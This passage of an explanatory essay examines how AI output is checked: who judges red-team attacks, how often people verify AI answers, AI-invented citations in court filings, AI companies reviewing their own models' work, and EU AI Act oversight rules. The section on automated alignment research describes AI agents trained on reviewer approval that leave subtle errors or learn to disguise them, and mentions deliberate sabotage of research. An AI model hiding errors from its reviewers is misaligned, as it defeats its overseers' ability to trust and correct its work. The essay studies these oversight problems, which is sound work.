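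Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and each method of attack. An organisation could do the same for each red-teamer who scores their own attacks. The researchers don't apply their argument to exercises meant only to find examples of bad behaviour, since a single confirmed example shows that a fault exists. There, a red-teamer who scores too generously mostly wastes a reviewer's time, and missing a real fault is the greater danger.

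### Separating the attacker from the judge

Feffer and colleagues found that human red-teamers most often only write the prompts, though some also judge the replies. Automated systems mostly use separate models for the two jobs. Some exercises with human attackers also have someone else judge the replies.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind exercise in which red-teamers' attacks were scored by other people. The 225 attackers produced 8,360 conversations, and two others rated each one on whether the model had broken a particular rule. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. People could do more than one of these jobs, but never on the same conversation. Google DeepMind paid them for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

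*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find faults in image generators. Attackers chose the images they considered harmful, and five professional raters checked each submission. The attacker earned a fifth of a point for every rater who found the prompt safe but the image unsafe, so attackers couldn't climb the leaderboard by overrating their own work.

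The measured success of an attack depends on who judges it. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which both a software tool and human annotators could award points for an attack. The software accounted for most of the successes of the paper's own team. Against one of the five models, the human annotators awarded that team no points.

A separate judge can also have a stake in the result. When a company pays outsiders for each fault they report, accepting a report costs the company money and exposes a flaw in its product. If the company's own staff decide which reports to accept, they may reject real faults, which could mean fewer false alarms but more misses.

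Judges need a clear definition of harm, but it may be better to withhold it from the attackers. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks under different instructions and found lower success rates when the instructions defined the harm. The instructions also differed in other ways, and the attackers were models, so this is only weak evidence that definitions narrow what attackers try.

### What a stranger might miss

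Attackers may understand a subtle harm better than a stranger who reads the transcript. In the image contest, attackers labelled 407 images as stereotypes or bias. At least one of the five raters used that label for 150 images, but three or more raters agreed on it for only three images. Attackers and raters disagreed much less about sexually explicit images. Attackers applied that label to 821 images, and at least three raters applied it to 769.

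Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds affect what they see as a stereotype, and say that the raters were probably less diverse than the attackers. The attackers may therefore have recognised stereotypes that the raters didn't know. They may also have stretched the label to fit images they wanted to submit, and we can't tell from the totals which happened.

The Google DeepMind exercise provides better evidence that background matters. When an attack targeted a particular group, members of that group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders did in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. But these judges had not carried out the attacks they rated, so an organisation can get much of this insight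 by choosing judges with the right background, without asking attackers to score themselves.

The judge may still lack context that only the attacker has, such as what a remark earlier in the conversation was meant to suggest. The attacker could explain this in a note, which the judge would read only after rating the conversation. The judge would then rate it again, and the organisation would keep both ratings. People tend to accept an answer that someone has proposed, so a judge who changes their mind after reading the note should have to point to the words in the reply that make it harmful.

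The organisation can check for some harms without relying on anyone's opinion. The charity could test a copy of its chatbot whose records contain only fictitious tenants. If the red-teamer obtained an address, the charity could look it up in those records to see whether the chatbot had leaked it or made it up.

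## Deployers who use a model and supervise it

Once the housing charity opens its chatbot to the public, the red-teamer's work is over and the charity, as the deployer, has to catch the chatbot's errors. Deployers usually adopt a model to save time, and checking its output uses up some of the time saved. The same applies to a law firm, an AI company or an analyst with one report to finish.

### How often people say they check

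Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute in May 2025 (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). In one open-ended question, they asked people whether they checked AI output, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

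Many of the people who checked AI's output didn't trust it or had seen it get things wrong. Others checked because the task mattered or because an error would embarrass them in front of a client. People who didn't check said they used AI only for unimportant things, trusted it, or thought checking would defeat the purpose of using it. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers.

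Skipping checks is risky because people who stop checking also stop finding errors. An analyst who has skipped the last 20 checks has no record of errors in those drafts and may conclude that there were none. In Lijo's model, a checker who underestimates the error rate loses far more time than one who overestimates it.

About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may not check when the only errors are hard to spot. For example, someone who had forgotten that the charity wanted arrears per household would see nothing suspicious in a neat table of arrears per tenant.

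Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source. The question was open-ended, so more people may do this without mentioning it, but some of those who "check" probably just reread the answer. The 75% figure is also self-reported and dates from a time when models made more obvious mistakes. The researchers themselves used AI to help write the code for their statistical analysis, and one of them validated it.

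People in the survey preferred being told to check the results over being told that AI makes mistakes. Four people marked "Verify the results" as helpful for every one who marked it as unhelpful, compared with a ratio of 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Several wanted to know how they should check. The survey didn't test whether either message leads people to find more errors.

When the person who used the model doesn't check its output, the checking often falls to whoever receives it. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534 about what they valued in colleagues and in AI, and what colleagues owe each other when they share AI-assisted work. They cite an earlier survey in which 38% of US desk workers had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that a colleague passes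 on. Those workers estimated they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

Because the sender saves time and the recipient loses it, a sender who considers only their own time will check too little. The recipient may not know that the work needs checking. Choudhuri and colleagues describe research in which people who disclosed using AI lost some of their coworkers' trust and seemed less competent. Senders therefore have a reason to withhold information that would make a recipient read more carefully.

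### Invented citations in court

Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for errors in court filings, so AI mistakes that would go unnoticed elsewhere tend to be found. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It contained 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

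The number of decisions seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth, and mostly credits better models and tools. But some of the decline may be because decisions are added to the database late. It had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the 1,390 from 2026 gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total. Charlotin has presumably added older decisions since then, and may later add more to the recent quarters.

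Most of the filings come from people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries from this group and 587 involving lawyers. A person representing themselves often produces, checks and signs the filing alone, while in a law firm three different people may do these jobs.

In the Alabama prison case *Johnson v. Dunn*, all three of the lawyers responsible worked for the same firm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) describes how two of their motions came to include five false citations:

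| Lawyer | Part in the motions | What the lawyer checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drafter | Wrote both motions, then signed and filed them | Read the added citations only for grammar and typing errors |
| A supervising partner | Reviewed both drafts and added citations from ChatGPT | Did not look up any of the citations |
| The head of the practice group | Allowed the use of their name on both motions | Skimmed one motion and did not read the other |

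The partner was supposed to check the work but also added new material, which nobody then checked because the group expected whoever added a citation to verify it. In effect, the lawyers relied on self-review for citations even though several people worked on the drafts. The head of the group had replied within about 15 minutes that the second motion needed no changes, and admitted to reading it less closely than a sole reviewer would have, because the partner had already reviewed it. Some of the Swiss nurses who double-checked medicines described relying on a colleague in the same way.

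The prisoner's lawyers found the false citations. The judge wrote that even a spot check would have exposed them, and publicly reprimanded all three lawyers responsible, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The judge did not punish the firm because it had taken reasonable precautions. In 2023 it had warned its lawyers that AI output could look well researched and be wrong, and it required them to get written permission and check everything. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that lawyers have kept filing invented citations despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

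The firm has since promised to confirm every citation before filing, and to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign even when a senior lawyer sent it. That means junior lawyers must check their boss's work. Airlines protect inspectors from the pressure to approve a boss's work by giving them separate supervisors, but the firm didn't announce anything similar.

A person may also receive work too late to check it properly before signing it. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault for false citations in a brief but fined only two of them. The third said the brief had arrived at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

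These cases show how checks fail, but not how often. Charlotin's database leaves out false citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If courts noticed half of the filings with invented citations, the 376 decisions from the third quarter would represent 752 faulty filings. That would be 7.5% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings, but less than 0.1% of a million.

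After the Alabama errors came to light, 28 lawyers from another firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the group's federal filings and found no more invented ones. An audit like this counts the filings without errors, but this one covered only a few lawyers, who probably wrote most of those filings without AI. It therefore doesn't show how often people miss a model's errors.

Invented citations are also among the easiest errors to confirm, since anyone with access to court records can look them up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client. The other side has no reason to report those arguments.

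### AI companies that supervise their own models

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Claude wrote 80% of the code at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share was over 90% with scripts and experiments included, according to The Decoder.

Claude is also speeding up Anthropic's research. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI assistance had made this work significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

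Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step in a research project than a human researcher had. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the test used moments just before the researcher took a wrong turn. A person is easier to beat at those moments than at randomly chosen ones, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement.

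Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. If Anthropic's own engineers work the same way, they know what the code is for but may not know why it works, much like the participants who missed over half of the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

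A model can also help with review. If TokenFeed's secondhand account is right, an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers at Anthropic missed. That would be a useful gain, especially since the same family of models wrote much of the code. But the figure can only include problems that someone eventually found.

People often discover mistakes in ordinary code when the program fails, but a mistake in judging whether a new model is safe may go unnoticed until people are already relying on the model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider what could go wrong if AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. They set aside the possibility that the agents deliberately sabotage the research.

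Their argument starts from the difference between tasks with clear answers, such as proving a theorem, and tasks that depend on judgement. Deciding whether an honesty test tells us anything about a much more capable model is a matter of judgement, and people may get such questions wrong in consistent ways. If developers train an agent on reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

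A made-up example shows what this does to a review. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones. Training then reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 74 | 9 |
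| Errors that escape | 26 | 17 |
| Detection rate | 74% | 35% |

Reviewers now find 9 errors instead of 74, so the research looks much better than before. It is better, since fewer errors escape, but reviewers catch a far smaller share of the errors that remain. If the agent then produces twice as much research, 34 errors escape, which is more than before training. Even without extra research, more errors could escape than before if training teaches the agent to disguise them. In this example, that would happen if more than 10 of the 72 obvious errors that training removed had instead become subtle.

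Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors that people miss. Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents may also rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Papers that are each sound can together support a misleading conclusion. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they are wrong only when an assumption they all share is false, the chance is 10%. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, so a company that counted their papers as independent evidence would be far too confident that its next model was safe.

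The best reply is that developers don't have to train agents on approval alone. They can reward correct proofs, working code and accurate predictions of experiments, and hope that an agent trained on these will also show good judgement. They can split a large question into smaller ones that people can check, with other models pointing out flaws. Human researchers also make errors and want to please reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch.

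This reply works well for code and experiments, where someone can test the result, but less well for the final judgement about whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if we can't tell good answers to a task from bad ones, we can't confirm that good judgement has carried over to it. Splitting up the question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and someone still has to combine the answers. In science, later work usually corrects such mistakes, but by then a company may already have released an unsafe model.

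Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test that could settle part of this. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI's help. The test would measure what share of the hidden errors the review process catches, although deliberately hidden errors may differ from those that training on approval leaves behind.

### What the EU AI Act requires

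Companies mostly choose how to check a model's work, but the European Union's AI Act sets some requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, mentions decisions about employment, credit, education and justice. The arrears report wouldn't be classed as high-risk, but a system that ranked applicants for a job at the charity would.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must give this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Neither article requires the overseers to work outside the department that uses the system, so they may share that department's interest in keeping the system running.

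These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators will find it hard to tell whether oversight works. They can see that a deployer has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would notice a wrong answer. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. But a deployer could test whether overseers notice wrong answers by planting some among the real outputs and counting how many they reject. A regulator could ask for that count and the number of correct outputs the overseers rejected.

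Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone by comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Under recital 73 of the Act, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate checks may be a sufficient record.

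The rule is meant to protect people from the consequences of a wrong match. If each checker alone would confirm 20 out of 100 wrong matches, the two together will confirm only four when their errors are unrelated. If they always make the same errors, they will confirm all 20, and the second check adds no protection.

The word "separately" seems to rule out a joint decision at one screen, but it doesn't clearly stop the second person from seeing what the first decided. Both people also know which match the system has proposed. They could therefore follow the wording of the rule without checking the answer independently. An extra person may add little under those conditions, as the examples of nurses who primed each other and annotators who saw a model's labels show. Two people who see the same output therefore only partly serve the rule's purpose.

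A deployer could do better by showing each checker the face from the camera beside several similar faces, without marking the one the system chose. Each checker would record an answer before seeing the other's. They would probably also reject more correct matches, but that is acceptable for a rule meant to prevent wrongful identification.

Even this wouldn't make the two checks fully independent. A system that searches a large database picks out the person who looks most like the face on camera, so a wrong match will often be a lookalike who could fool two careful people. At least one checker should therefore check something other than the face, such as whether the matched person was in another city at the time.
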